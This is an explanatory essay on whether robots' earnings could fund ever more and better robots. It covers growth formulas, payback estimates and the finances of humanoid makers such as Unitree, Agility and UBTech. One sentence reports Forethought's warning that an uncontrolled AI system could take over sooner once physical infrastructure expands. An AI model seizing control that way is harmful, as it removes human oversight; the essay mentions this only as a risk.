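# Can robots pay for more and better robots? The reinvestment loop and whether it leads to runaway automation

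## The loop and what would count as runaway

A robot is a machine that does physical work under computer control. Examples include welding arms in car factories, driverless vehicles and humanoids, the human-shaped machines that companies such as Tesla and Unitree are developing. Firms buy robots, like other equipment, to do work that customers will pay for. If a robot brings in more than it costs to run, its owner can put the surplus toward another robot. In principle, a few robots could finance a great many through this reinvestment loop. Economists and AI researchers disagree about whether such a loop would slow down, hold its pace or keep speeding up.

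The loop has four steps:

1. A robot does paid work, such as moving pallets in a warehouse.
2. Its owner has money left after paying for power, repairs, software and supervision.
3. The owner spends some of that money on more robots, on the workers and factories that build them, or on better designs.
4. The next robots earn more, and the owner returns to step 2 with a larger sum.

In an invented example, an owner has ten robots that cost $50,000 each, and each earns $25,000 a year after running costs. The payback time, meaning how long a robot must work before its net earnings equal its cost, is two years. The owner spends 80% of the year's $250,000 (the reinvestment share) on four more robots, while one of the original ten wears out (a retirement rate of 10% a year). The robot stock, or number of working robots, rises from ten to thirteen. If nothing else changes, it grows by 30% a year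 and doubles in a little over two and a half years.

Step 4 is ambiguous because earnings can rise in two ways. Thirteen robots earn more than ten even if all of them are identical. But a new robot may also earn more than an old one because it is cheaper, works faster or can do jobs the old one couldn't. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a survey of growth models, similarly distinguishes machines that can replicate themselves from machines that can improve themselves. Much of the argument about runaway automation depends on improvement, since extra copies of the same machine tend to produce growth at a constant rate.

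AI also enters the design at the improvement step. A robot may be called "AI-designed" because an AI system shaped its body, wrote or trained its control software, or improved its production process. The label can therefore cover a robot whose body humans designed, if an AI system reorganised the factory that makes it.

### Who pays and who builds

Two different loops answer to the description so far, and confusing them makes robots look much closer to reproducing themselves than they are.

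In the financial loop, revenue from robots pays for more robots, which people build. For example, a haulage firm might use the earnings from one driverless truck to buy another that human workers assembled. In the physical loop, robots build robots. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes robot factories that build more and better robot factories. It calls the resulting growth an industrial explosion and forecasts three stages, beginning with people working under AI direction. No single robot would need to copy itself, because the machines would make parts for one another and reproduce as a group.

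The financial loop can run without the physical one, and so far humanoids depend on human-organised production. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) models humanoids as a population and separates "Direct" production, in which existing robots need not take part, from "Replicative" production, in which they help make the next ones. It classes present-day humanoids as Direct. Its main scenario still has the stock rising from about 10,000 in 2025 to a billion in 2050, with part of the growth proportional to the number of robots already in service, because the human-run industry around them expands too. The scenario is weak evidence about the future, since the billion is a Morgan Stanley projection and the shape of the path to it comes from the bank's scenario for the United States. But it does show that growth in the number of robots can look like reproduction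 when humans are still organising production, so fast growth alone is not evidence that robots are building robots.

The physical loop does not strictly need the financial one either, because robots could build robots with borrowed money or government funding. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on what very rapid AI progress would bring, argues that if robots paid for themselves within months, outsiders would invest heavily and the number of robots could grow faster than their earnings alone could fund. Growth would then be limited by how fast factories could make robots, at least until the market was saturated.

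In the long run, the loops differ in their supply of workers. A firm in the financial loop can have plenty of money and still find nobody to staff the next factory. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that this is why today's economies consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of their investment on replacing worn-out equipment, because extra factories would stand idle. If robots could do all the work of making robots, including the mining, the power supply and the chips, factories would produce their own workforce. That condition is hard to meet, since a robot that tightens bolts on other robots does very little of the work required. Zaccone and colleagues allow for a long middle phase in which robots help in the factories but human-organised production still accounts for most of the output.

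### Saturation, steady compounding and runaway growth

The number of robots could grow in three ways, whoever builds them. In saturation, growth slows until the stock levels off. In steady compounding, the stock grows at a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time. In runaway growth, the percentage rate keeps rising, so each doubling is quicker than the last. The table gives an example of each, starting from 1,000 robots.

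| End of period | Saturation | Steady compounding | Runaway growth |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Start | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 |
| 3 | 3,750 | 8,000 | 24,000 |
| 4 | 4,219 | 16,000 | 120,000 |
| 5 | 4,482 | 32,000 | 720,000 |

In the saturation column, the growth rate halves every period, from 100% to 50% to 25% and so on, and the stock never exceeds about 4,770. The runaway column extends an illustration from Trammell and Korinek in which robots double in number in the first year and triple in the second. The growth path depends on how many machines one machine can build in a year. If that number stays fixed in an economy where machines can replace human labour, the stock compounds steadily, but if it rises, growth runs away. All three columns show the same stock at the end of the first period, so an investor cannot tell from one spectacular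 year of robot sales which path the industry is on.

A more useful check is to ask what happens to yearly additions, net of scrapped machines, when the stock doubles. Suppose 1,000 robots gain 200 in a year. If 2,000 robots gain 400, growth is steady at 20%. If they gain 500, the rate has risen to 25% and growth is running away, and if they gain 300 it has dropped to 15%. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, use the same idea for AI progress, which accelerates when doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give it an exact form. They write about AI systems that improve AI, but the mathematics carries over. With N for the robot stock and Ṅ for its net additions per year, the quantity to watch is the elasticity

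E = d log Ṅ / d log N,

which is the percentage rise in yearly additions that comes with a 1% rise in the stock. Above 1, the growth rate climbs as the stock grows. Below 1, it falls. At exactly 1 it stays constant, a case that Cunningham and colleagues call a knife-edge.

The natural starting point for robots that build robots is exactly 1, a value that would be a coincidence for new ideas. Davidson and colleagues observe that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, as long as there are enough resources. Any improvement in the robots themselves then raises the number above 1, and scarcer materials or customers lower it below 1.

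The robot stock can keep growing without levelling off even when the elasticity is below 1. If a factory adds 500 robots every year, its percentage growth rate falls but its stock never levels off. In the human-organised scenario of Zaccone and colleagues, the growth rate drops steeply, but the stock is still growing by nearly 10% a year in 2050 and reaches about four billion by 2100 if the same trend continues. In their model, the stock can also level off even when robots build new robots faster than old ones wear out, if each robot contributes less to production as the stock grows.

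Cunningham and colleagues add the condition that the acceleration must happen while inputs from outside the loop stay constant. If investors double their funding of robot makers one year and triple it the next, the robot stock may well accelerate even though the robots' earnings contributed nothing to the acceleration. A real loop can also have very little effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of the Xerox 914, a 1959 photocopier that must have saved some time for the Xerox engineers working on its successors. Better copiers thus helped to produce better copiers, but the effect died out almost at once.

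### A fast doubling and an accelerating one

A robot stock that doubles every year grows from 1,000 to about a million in ten years and a billion in twenty. According to Forethought, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, or roughly 12% growth a year. Doubling every year would be extremely fast by comparison, but it would still be steady compounding, because the tenth doubling would take as long as the first. Growth can also be runaway in the strict sense and still be slow for a long time. If the growth rate starts at 2% and is multiplied by 1.1 each year, the stock takes about 16 years to double once.

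Writers use "explosion" for both steady compounding and accelerating growth. Binder's industrial explosion is a fully automated economy that doubles its physical output about once a year with production methods fixed as they were in 2017, so it compounds steadily. Davidson and colleagues also allow for an intelligence explosion without acceleration, if replacing human researchers with AI makes progress much faster and the pace then holds. In Forethought's note, the growth rate stays constant if robot technology does, resource limits aside, and doubles when robots become twice as easy to make.

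Cunningham and colleagues use the word far more strictly, only for a quantity that goes to infinity in finite time. A stock would do this if its first doubling took a year, the next six months, the one after that three months, and so on, because infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. Trammell and Korinek's robots would not qualify, because their number is enormous but finite at every date. No real stock of machines can become infinite, and Zaccone and colleagues treat their own fastest curves as a sign that the model has left out some constraint. They use "self-amplifying" for any stock in which robots build robots faster than they retire, whether at a constant or a rising rate. Even if they all agreed that the number of robots would double every year, Binder could call this an explosion, Zaccone and colleagues could call it self-amplifying, and Cunningham and colleagues could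 call it a knife-edge.

The speed matters to these writers because of what the machines would make and who would control them. Forethought's note argues that cheap physical labour could relieve hunger and disease and give everyone comforts that only the very rich enjoy now. Binder estimates that bringing the whole world to the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. That is a little over three doublings, which would take a few years at one doubling a year and most of a century at one every 25 years. Fast doubling also worries people who think about war, because a country with a two-year lead in an economy that doubles yearly would have four times its rival's production. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that authoritarian states might reinvest a larger share of their output and so pull ahead of democracies. Forethought also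 warns that an AI system outside human control could overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to a takeover depend on new physical infrastructure. It expects the extra energy and computing power to speed up AI development too. The group presents its note as rough research and says it is less confident than usual in the methods and conclusions.

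## What a robot earns and how soon it pays for another

If a fleet of robots grows only on its own earnings, its growth rate depends on four numbers. Let π stand for what one robot earns in a year after running costs, c for the full cost of buying and installing it, s for the reinvestment share and δ for the retirement rate. A fleet of N robots earns Nπ a year. The owner puts sNπ of this into new machines, which buys sNπ/c of them, while δN old ones wear out. Subtracting the losses from the purchases and dividing by N gives the yearly growth rate:

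g = s·π/c − δ

If g stays constant, the stock doubles every ln 2 / g years, or roughly 0.7 / g. By this formula, the ten-robot fleet in the earlier example doubles in 2.3 years. This is slightly less than the figure given there, because here the owner buys robots continuously as money comes in, instead of once a year.

When s·π/c is smaller than δ, g is negative and the fleet shrinks unless somebody adds outside money. The payback time is c/π, and if robots last L years on average, δ is about 1/L, so the fleet grows only if the payback time is shorter than s × L. An owner who reinvests everything needs robots that pay for themselves before they wear out, and an owner who reinvests half needs them to do it in half their working life. A robot with a three-year payback and a five-year life is profitable, but a fleet of them shrinks if the owner takes out half the earnings.

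### Three estimates of payback time

Three published estimates put the payback time at under six months. All three are for future robots that can do manual work as well as people and are controlled by much better AI than today's.

| | Forethought | *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | Binder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human pay replaced | $40,000 a year | $50,000 a year | $30 an hour |
| Hours and productivity | 3 times the hours, 2 times the productivity | 5 times the hours | 8,760 hours a year at human speed |
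| Value of a year's work | $240,000 | $250,000 | about $263,000 |
| Yearly running costs | none | $25,000 | none |
| Cost of the robot | $100,000 | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Payback time | about 5 months | under 6 months | about 6 weeks |

The yearly earnings are close, so most of the difference in payback time comes from the price of the robot. Binder reasons that a humanoid uses parts similar to a car's and should cost tens of thousands of dollars if built in the same volumes as cars. Unitree already sells a child-sized model for around $13,500. Forethought picked $100,000 from a range of $30,000 to $150,000 for 2025 robots. At $100,000, Binder's robot would take about four and a half months to earn back its price.

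The estimates also all assume optimistically long working hours. On a single shift of 2,000 hours a year at human speed, Forethought's robot would take two and a half years to pay for itself, and Binder's would take six months. The robot in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* would take four years if its running costs stayed the same.

All three value the robot's work at the wage it replaces. A customer will pay that much only if no cheaper machine can do the job. Ben Armstrong, who directs MIT's Industrial Performance Center, told the New York Times that humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem" (quoted in Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster*, 2026). If a fixed arm or a conveyor could do the job, the cost of that machine limits what a humanoid can earn, however high the local wage. Earnings would also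 fall as more robots competed for the same work.

### Why payback time is not doubling time

If the owner reinvests everything and the robots don't wear out, the formula gives a doubling time of about 0.7 times the payback time, because each new robot starts earning at once. A fleet with a five-month payback would then double in three and a half months. If the owner reinvests half, doubling takes about seven months, and wear lengthens it further.

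Waiting for delivery matters too, especially when payback is quick. Suppose a robot starts work τ years after the owner orders it. The robots that start today come from the earnings of an earlier fleet, which was smaller by a factor of e^(−gτ), so the growth rate has to satisfy

g = (s·π/c)·e^(−gτ) − δ.

With full reinvestment, instant delivery and no wear, the number of Binder's robots would double in about four weeks. A six-month wait for delivery would raise the doubling time to a little over three months.

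A robot in Binder's fully automated economy pays for itself in six weeks, but the economy takes about a year to double, or 20 months if it reinvests half its output, because a robot also needs a building, tools and power. Robots and chips are only a small part of what the economy must produce, so most of the doubling time is spent producing everything else.

Forethought has two reasons of its own for lengthening its five-month figure. New factories cost more than rented capacity, and haste costs extra.

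The current price of a robot includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the factory's owner expects to spread that cost over perhaps ten years of production. If the robot stock is to double in one year, new factories have to earn back their cost within that year, so each robot's share becomes ten times as large. Suppose the share is now $20,000 of a $100,000 price. For a one-year doubling, it rises to $200,000, so the robot effectively costs $280,000 but earns only $240,000 in that year. For a two-year doubling, the share is $100,000, so the robot costs $180,000 and earns $480,000 over the two years. On these numbers, a robot's earnings equal its cost when the doubling time is about 13 months.

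Haste is also a problem, because a new factory now takes one to two years to build. To double the robots in five months, builders would have to finish factories in weeks, which Forethought expects to be very expensive and perhaps impossible without better technology. It thinks both problems largely disappear at a doubling time of around two years, so it raises its estimate to one to two years. It then lowers the estimate to about a year or less by assuming that human mental work makes up half the cost of building robots and that AI could do this work almost for free. Forethought puts less weight on this method than on comparing factories' output with the value of their equipment. Its final estimate for the real world is an initial doubling time of a few years, and it notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

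*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes no such adjustment in its payback calculation, which leaves out the time needed to build factories. It calls the result "more like a soft lower bound" on growth, because outside investors could add to what the robots earn. That description is too generous, since growth would fall below the bound if owners reinvested only a small share of the earnings or had to wait for factories to fill their orders.

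### A fast case and a shrinking one

The formula can give very different results for robots with the same price. The inputs in these two cases are illustrative.

In the fast case, a robot earns $240,000 a year and costs $100,000. The owner reinvests half the earnings, and a fifth of the robots wear out each year. The growth rate is 0.5 × 2.4 − 0.2 = 1.0 per year, so the stock doubles in about eight months. The fleet would still grow slightly if the owner took out 90% of the earnings.

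In the shrinking case, a robot works 4,000 hours a year at 40% of the speed of a $20-an-hour worker. It does $32,000 worth of work a year and needs $12,000 of upkeep, which leaves $20,000. With the same $100,000 cost, full reinvestment and a retirement rate of 25%, g is 0.2 − 0.25 = −0.05. The fleet shrinks by 5% a year because each robot takes five years to pay for itself but lasts four on average.

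Small improvements make a large difference to this second fleet, because upkeep costs the same however much a robot earns. Raising the robots' speed from 40% to 46% of a person's would stop the fleet from shrinking. At 80%, net earnings would be 2.6 times as high, and the fleet would double in about two and a half years.

### Speed, hours and working life

Measured robot speeds range from about a third of a person's speed to somewhat faster than a person, depending on the task. UBTech, a humanoid maker in Shenzhen, says its Walker S2 is 30 to 50% as productive as a person, and only on tasks such as stacking boxes and quality control. The company hopes to reach 80% by 2027, according to The Irish Times' *Robots only half as efficient as humans, says leading Chinese producer* (2026). In August 2026, BMW's logistics vice-president described the humanoids on trial at its South Carolina plant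 as "still slower than humans", Carscoops reports.

Robots have caught up with people on some narrow tasks. In a ten-hour parcel-sorting contest, the latest humanoid from the Californian company Figure AI handled 12,732 packages and a human intern handled 12,924, according to company figures reported in Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoid robot nearly matches intern in sorting test*. But each robot has to recharge after three to four hours, and AI Directory reports that Figure rotated them to keep its sorting line going. Nearly matching one person therefore took more than one robot, which raises the cost of the work.

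Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports the best result against a worker. A PIABOT Robotics robot tapped holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, compared with about 18 for a worker, so at its best it did 40% more per hour. The report also gives an 18-month payback estimate from Aitu, a Chinese company whose robots separate and position fabric for sewing. At that rate, a fleet of robots that each last five years would double in about a year and a half if all its earnings were reinvested. Xinhua doesn't give the price or wage behind the estimate, and the robots are still in production trials on narrow tasks.

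A slow robot can still be worth having if it works long hours. One that works at 40% of human speed for 8,000 hours a year does the work of 1.6 full-time employees. The Walker S2 can change its own battery, so it can run almost continuously, according to MERICS, a German institute that studies China. As of January 2026, though, a person still had to change its hands between tasks.

There is little evidence that robots can work such long hours for a whole year. The longest continuous run cited here is from AgiBot, another Chinese maker. Eight of its robots worked around the clock on a tablet production line from 23 to 28 June 2026, according to the Shanghai government's *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'* (2026). IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* gives the run's length as 140 hours, less than 2% of a year, and its success rate as 99.9%.

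The best-documented long trial is at BMW, where Figure's previous model loaded sheet metal for welding. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* reports more than 1,250 hours of running time over 11 months, on ten-hour weekday shifts. Assembly Magazine (2025) reports that two robots were used, so each ran for about 625 hours. Binder's robot would reach 625 hours in 26 days. The BMW trial was a pilot, so the low total may reflect the schedule more than the machines' limits.

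In the pilot, the robots loaded more than 90,000 parts, three to a cycle, or roughly one cycle every 150 seconds on average. The line required a cycle in 84 seconds. The robots may have spent some of the extra time waiting for other equipment. Figure says it aimed for more than 99% correct placement and no human interventions per shift, but it publishes only the targets, so the cost of supervision is unknown. BMW Group confirms the total of more than 30,000 cars but gives the period as ten months.

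Human help is likely to cost more outside the factory. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure's humanoids completed 56% of trials of tasks such as folding towels and making beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. If someone has to stand by to handle the other 44%, the robot saves much less than a full wage.

Nobody has run a large fleet of humanoids for long enough to measure its retirement rate. The forearm was the part that failed most often in Figure's robots at BMW, but Figure withdrew the whole fleet because it had a new model, roughly a year and a half after it first got the old one running. A robot can thus leave service long before it wears out, so a δ that counts only breakdowns will be too low when designs change quickly.

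### What the prices imply

Agility Robotics, an American company preparing to go public, has released the most complete set of prices. Crowe (2026), in *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*, takes them from the company's filing with the US securities regulator. A customer can buy its humanoid, Digit, for about $200,000 plus $20,000 for deployment, and then pay $36,000 a year for software and maintenance. Customers can also rent one for $8,500 a month, plus $25,000 for deployment. Agility assumes each robot will last five years.

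*Agility Robotics* (Sankar, 2026), an investor's analysis of the same filing, estimates that warehouse labour costs an employer $24 to $28 an hour. At $26 an hour, 4,000 hours of human work costs $104,000. A Digit that works those hours at human speed therefore saves its buyer $68,000 after software and maintenance. The table compares this with the illustrative cases and includes lower speeds, because a robot's price does not determine how much work it does. The table excludes electricity and supervision.

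| Case | π | c | s | δ | g |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Fast case | $240,000 | $100,000 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Agility rents out a Digit | $87,000 | $150,000 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| Customer buys a Digit, human speed | $68,000 | $220,000 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| The same at 80% of human speed | $47,200 | $220,000 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.01 |
| Shrinking case | $20,000 | $100,000 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.05 |
| Customer buys a Digit, 50% of human speed | $16,000 | $220,000 | 1 | 0.20 | −0.13 |

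For a buyer who runs two shifts, the threshold is about 77% of human speed, close to UBTech's 2027 target for its own robot. At human speed, the fleet would grow 11% a year and take more than six years to double. Paying one attendant for every ten robots, at the same $26 an hour, would cut that growth to about 6% a year. At half of human speed, the top of UBTech's range, the result is worse than in the shrinking case because Digit costs more than twice as much to install. If each Digit worked 8,000 hours a year at human speed, the fleet would double in about 14 months. Agility's robots have logged a total of 65,000 hours across nine customer sites, about as many as seven or eight robots would log by running nonstop for a year.

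Renting looks better for Agility because it pays what the robot costs to build, not what a customer would pay for it. Sankar puts the build cost at about $150,000 per robot at launch, plus roughly $15,000 a year for servicing, and says the deployment fee covers installation. On those figures, the robot pays back its build cost in about 21 months. But the calculation leaves out engineers, offices and sales staff. It also depends on customers renewing. If they all left when a three-year contract ended and Agility could not place the robots elsewhere, δ would rise to about 0.33 and g would fall to 0.25. Sankar calculates that a customer has to use Digit for around 330 hours a month, or about two shifts, before it costs no more than human labour. He also suspects that Agility has written off some older robots before the assumed five years were up, although the filing does not identify them.

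Agility aims to build each robot for $75,000 when it makes 1,000 a year and $30,000 when it makes 10,000. At $30,000, with the rent unchanged, a robot would pay for itself in about four months and the fleet could double in about three. That is close to the optimistic estimates, even though it assumes ordinary rental income rather than income from round-the-clock labour. But Agility would reach the lower cost only at high volume, and it would have to spend about $150 million building the first 1,000 robots before most of their rent came in.

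## Who pays for growth today: robot makers' revenue, profits and investors

According to Crowe, Agility reported $1.8 million in revenue ahead of its planned listing. That is just over 1% of the $150 million it would need for its first 1,000 robots. Investors have to supply the difference, as they do for most humanoid makers. Even Unitree, which makes a profit, has raised far more than it has earned.

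A maker can also be profitable, and even pay for its own expansion, when its robots earn nothing for their buyers. When Unitree sells a humanoid to a university, it can spend the profit on making more robots, but the university paid from a research budget, not from anything a robot earned. The reinvestment loop closes only when buyers make enough money from their robots to buy more.

### What the makers earn

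The three Chinese companies with the most useful figures are Unitree (which makes humanoids and four-legged robots), AgiBot and UBTech. The table gives amounts of money in millions of yuan, and a dollar is worth roughly 6.8 yuan.

| Company and period | Revenue | Net profit | Research | Humanoids |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Unitree, 2024 | 392 | 95 | 70 | – |
| Unitree, 2025 | 1,700 | 278 | 90 (nine months) | over 5,500 shipped |
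| Unitree, January–September 2026 | 1,817 | 387 | 263 | about 5,500 made by May |
| AgiBot, 2025 | 1,050 | – | – | 5,000 made since its founding |
| AgiBot, first half of 2026 | nearly 2,000 | – | – | 9,700 shipped |
| UBTech, 2024 | 1,305 | −1,093 | – | – |
| UBTech, first half of 2025 | 621 | −440 | 218 | 45 full-size |
| UBTech, first half of 2026 | 1,269 | −339 | 303 | 921 full-size |

China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026) reports Unitree's 2025 revenue and profit from its prospectus, and Global Times' *Unitree's post-IPO results show strong revenue growth* (2026) gives the company's 2026 figures. AgiBot's revenue figure comes from the company itself, and Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) reports it without a profit figure. Gasgoo's *UBTech Reports 1.27 Billion Yuan in First-Half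 Revenue* (2026) gives UBTech's 2026 revenue and loss, and a Russian report, *Выручка от гуманоидных роботов UBTech выросла на 1445%* (2026), gives its research spending. UBTech's 2024 loss excludes one-off items.

The robot counts are hard to compare. HK01's *2026年上半年人形機械人銷量TOP10 優必選出貨逾1.6萬台位居榜首* (2026) ranks UBTech first in the world, with 16,123 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, but 15,202 of them were not full-size. AgiBot also claims first place, with 9,700 robots and 43% of the market. HK01 estimated Unitree's 2026 figure from the company's production announcements.

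Excluding one-off items, Unitree's profit fell by 19% to 349 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026, while revenue rose by 56%. Reported net profit rose by 270%, largely because a one-off charge of about 350 million yuan for employee shares had reduced the 2025 figure. Much of the fall in profit excluding one-off items came from research spending, which nearly tripled, and research is what a company in a reinvestment loop should be spending on. But even before research spending, that profit rose by only 18%, from 521 million yuan to about 612 million, far less than revenue, because selling costs tripled and the profit margin on each sale shrank.

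Unitree's profits have been under pressure all year. Net income fell by 53% in the first quarter, according to Yicai's *Chinese Robot Makers Soar as Unitree Closes In on USD619 Million IPO* (2026). In the third quarter it was 113 million yuan, about half of what analysts had forecast, The Standard's *Unitree's quarterly revenue surges 70pc in test for China's robotics sector* reports. Unitree spent 19% of that quarter's revenue on research. The company attributed its slower sales growth in the first half partly to stronger competition and weaker enthusiasm for the industry, according to The Standard's *Unitree swings to profit of 274m yuan in H1* (2026).

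UBTech is still losing money, but it has come much closer to covering its costs other than research. Its loss in the first half of 2026 exceeded its research spending by 36 million yuan, down from 222 million a year earlier. If sales keep growing at the same margin, UBTech could soon cover those other costs, and then some of its research as well. But it expects to spend more than 700 million yuan on research this year, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese Robot Makers’ Profits Remain Under Pressure in First Half* (2026).

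Among smaller Chinese makers, Rokae's loss shrank 13% to 79 million yuan in the same six months, while Dobot's grew 164% to 108 million because it more than doubled its research spending. There are no comparable public accounts for the best-known American projects, because Figure is privately held and Tesla does not report the revenue and costs of its humanoid, Optimus, separately.

### How much Unitree could pay for itself

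Unitree is the best company for testing whether a robot maker can fund its own growth, because it has profits to reinvest. The next table compares the cash from its business with the cash from investors, in millions of yuan.

| | 2024 | 2025 | January–September 2026 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Cash from operations | 192 | 672 | 194 |
| Cash from investors | 860 | 675 | 6,100 |

The figures for investors are net cash from financing for 2024 and 2025 and, for 2026, the proceeds of Unitree's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. Operations supplied 36% of the total in 2024 and 2025 combined, but only about 12% when the IPO is included.

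These percentages overstate how much Unitree has depended on investors. Operating cash is what remains after the company has paid for research, so its customers were already covering that expense. Much of the investors' money went into financial products held as savings. Until the IPO, Unitree could probably have kept going without new investors, though with less money in reserve if sales had dropped.

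However, Unitree's planned spending exceeds its profits. Before the IPO, the company planned 4.2 billion yuan of projects: about 2.0 billion for AI models, 1.1 billion for robot hardware, 0.4 billion for new products and 0.6 billion for a factory. Excluding one-off items, it is making about 465 million yuan a year in profit, enough to pay for the factory in 16 months. Over three years, profits at this level would cover a third of the whole programme, or nearly three-fifths if the programme replaced current research instead of adding to it.

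Unitree can therefore afford to make more of its current robots much more easily than it can afford to develop better ones. This is a problem for the reinvestment loop, because most of the case for accelerating growth depends on better robots. The calculation also covers only Unitree's own factory, and its suppliers need money to expand too.

Another measure of self-funding is how fast Unitree's equity (its assets minus its debts) would grow from profit alone. Equity was 2.61 billion yuan at the end of 2025. The 387 million yuan of profit in the next nine months was enough to raise it by 15%. At that pace, equity would double in just under four years. It actually more than tripled to 8.91 billion yuan in those nine months, according to IT之家's *宇树科技上市后首份财报公布* (2026). Profit accounted for about 6% of the increase, and the IPO for nearly all the rest.

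Even before its IPO, Unitree was limited by hiring as well as money. Its staff grew from 328 at the end of 2024 to 480 in September 2025, including 175 people in research and 116 in production, but orders grew faster than it could recruit. The company spent 50 million yuan on outsourced labour in the first nine months of 2025, mostly for simple assembly, testing and warehouse work, compared with 19 million in all of 2024.

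### How investors change the loop

Outside money adds a term to the growth formula. If investors put in F a year, a fleet of N robots grows at

g = s·π/c + F/(cN) − δ.

The earlier fleet of $100,000 robots shrinks by 5% a year without outside investment. If investors add $30 million a year to a fleet of 1,000, they buy 300 extra robots and the fleet grows by 25% in the first year. This would look like a healthy business from the sales figures alone.

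The same $30 million a year has less effect as the fleet grows. At 6,000 robots, the 300 that investors buy each year only make up for the 5% that the fleet's earnings cannot replace, and growth stops. To keep the fleet growing at 25%, investors would have to raise their contribution by 25% every year. If they stopped contributing, the fleet would start shrinking again.

When robots are profitable enough to attract investors, past earnings no longer limit growth. An investor who wants a yearly return of r will buy robots as long as π/c − δ is greater than r. This expression is also the growth formula with full reinvestment, so the return on a robot equals the rate at which a self-funded fleet would grow. For a Digit that works two shifts at human speed, both are 11%. Investors who were content with 10% could double a fleet of these Digits at once, or multiply it by ten, if somebody could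 build the robots and enough customers had work for them at the same pay.

Denain and Rivière (2026) make a similar assumption about much more capable robots in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI. They expect that capital would essentially stop being a constraint if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work, and they look to factories and parts for the limits instead. This seems right if the robots' earnings are already visible. Today's investors have to decide before they can see those earnings, so they rely on forecasts of π and c.

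Forecasts can change much faster than earnings. Shortly before Unitree reported weak third-quarter results, JPMorgan raised its target price for the company's shares from 300 to 995 yuan, according to 聯合新聞網's *上市後首份季報 宇樹科技第3季淨利潤年降17.3%* (2026). Unitree's chairman, Wang Xingxing, had said that a breakthrough in AI for physical work might come within one to three years, after earlier saying it could take up to ten. JPMorgan raised its forecast of Unitree's humanoid sales in 2028 from 41,000 to 111,000 and now expects an adjusted profit of 3.2 billion yuan that year, about seven times the present rate.

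Most of that upgrade depends on Unitree beating its rivals. JPMorgan raised its forecast of the company's world market share from 8% to 21%, while the implied total market rose only from about 510,000 humanoids (41,000 sales at an 8% share) to about 530,000 (111,000 at 21%). A higher share price can help Unitree raise money, but it is weak evidence of how fast the world's number of robots will grow.

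Expectations matter even more for companies with shorter records. AgiBot was worth $2.07 billion in March 2025, according to Reuters' *Chinese robot maker AgiBot plans Hong Kong IPO next year, sources say* (2025). By July 2026 it was reportedly seeking a valuation of $20 billion and expected to have revenue of 4 billion yuan for the year, according to The Standard's *Chinese robot maker AgiBot starts Hong Kong IPO process, Securities Times reports* (2026). That valuation is about 34 times the expected revenue. AI² Robotics, a Shenzhen company that makes humanoids on wheels, raised nearly 5 billion yuan in a single round, according to The Standard's *AI² Robotics prepares for Hong Kong IPO* (2026). Unitree would need more than ten years to earn that much at its present rate of profit.

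Investor funding can also shrink quickly. Unitree's shares rose more than fivefold on their first day of trading in August 2026 and then fell 55% from their peak, according to Reuters' *China Slows Humanoid Robot IPO Rush As Hype Outruns Reality*. Regulators responded by informally holding back other humanoid makers' listings. One source called this an effective freeze, while another said there was no formal ban. The valuations of some unlisted robot businesses had already fallen by 30 to 50%. Unitree already had its IPO money and could keep spending, but at least half a dozen other companies were still preparing to list.

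By late October, Unitree's shares had rebounded by more than 65% in two weeks, though its profits had not improved in that time. A reinvestment loop funded by retained earnings would be slower, but such swings in share price would affect it much less.

### Who buys humanoids

The strongest reason to doubt that sales growth comes from useful work is who buys the robots. Denain and Rivière judge that most current humanoid purchases are for research or marketing, because the robots can do little useful work. They therefore treat the rapid growth in humanoid production as a poor guide to the future. Research labs may buy several robots each, but the number of labs is limited, and a shop that uses a humanoid to attract visitors gets less from it once every other shop has one.

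Unitree sells mainly to universities, research institutes and technology companies, and it also sells humanoids for teaching and performances. In its listing documents, the company warned that large-scale commercial use of humanoids remained uncertain. It had tested its own general-purpose AI model in settings such as its factory but had not yet put the model into products on a large scale.

Unitree's four-legged robots are better evidence for the loop. The company sold 33,294 of them from 2023 to 2025, compared with 5,632 humanoids, and they brought in 42% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025. Denain and Rivière attribute the growth of four-legged robots in general to inspection, security and surveillance, jobs that customers would otherwise pay people to do. Some of Unitree's profit may therefore come from robots whose work is worth what they cost, although it also sells many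 four-legged models to researchers and hobbyists.

Industrial orders are a small part of total orders for humanoids. In August 2025, AgiBot announced a deal worth tens of millions of yuan to put nearly 100 robots in factories run by the car-parts maker Fulin Precision. By the end of June 2026, AgiBot had produced 15,000 robots and said that more than 1,000 were in use in industry, shops and services, according to HK01. If the number in use was close to 1,000, it was about 7% of AgiBot's output. The company also says it builds to order and does not make robots just to raise its production figures.

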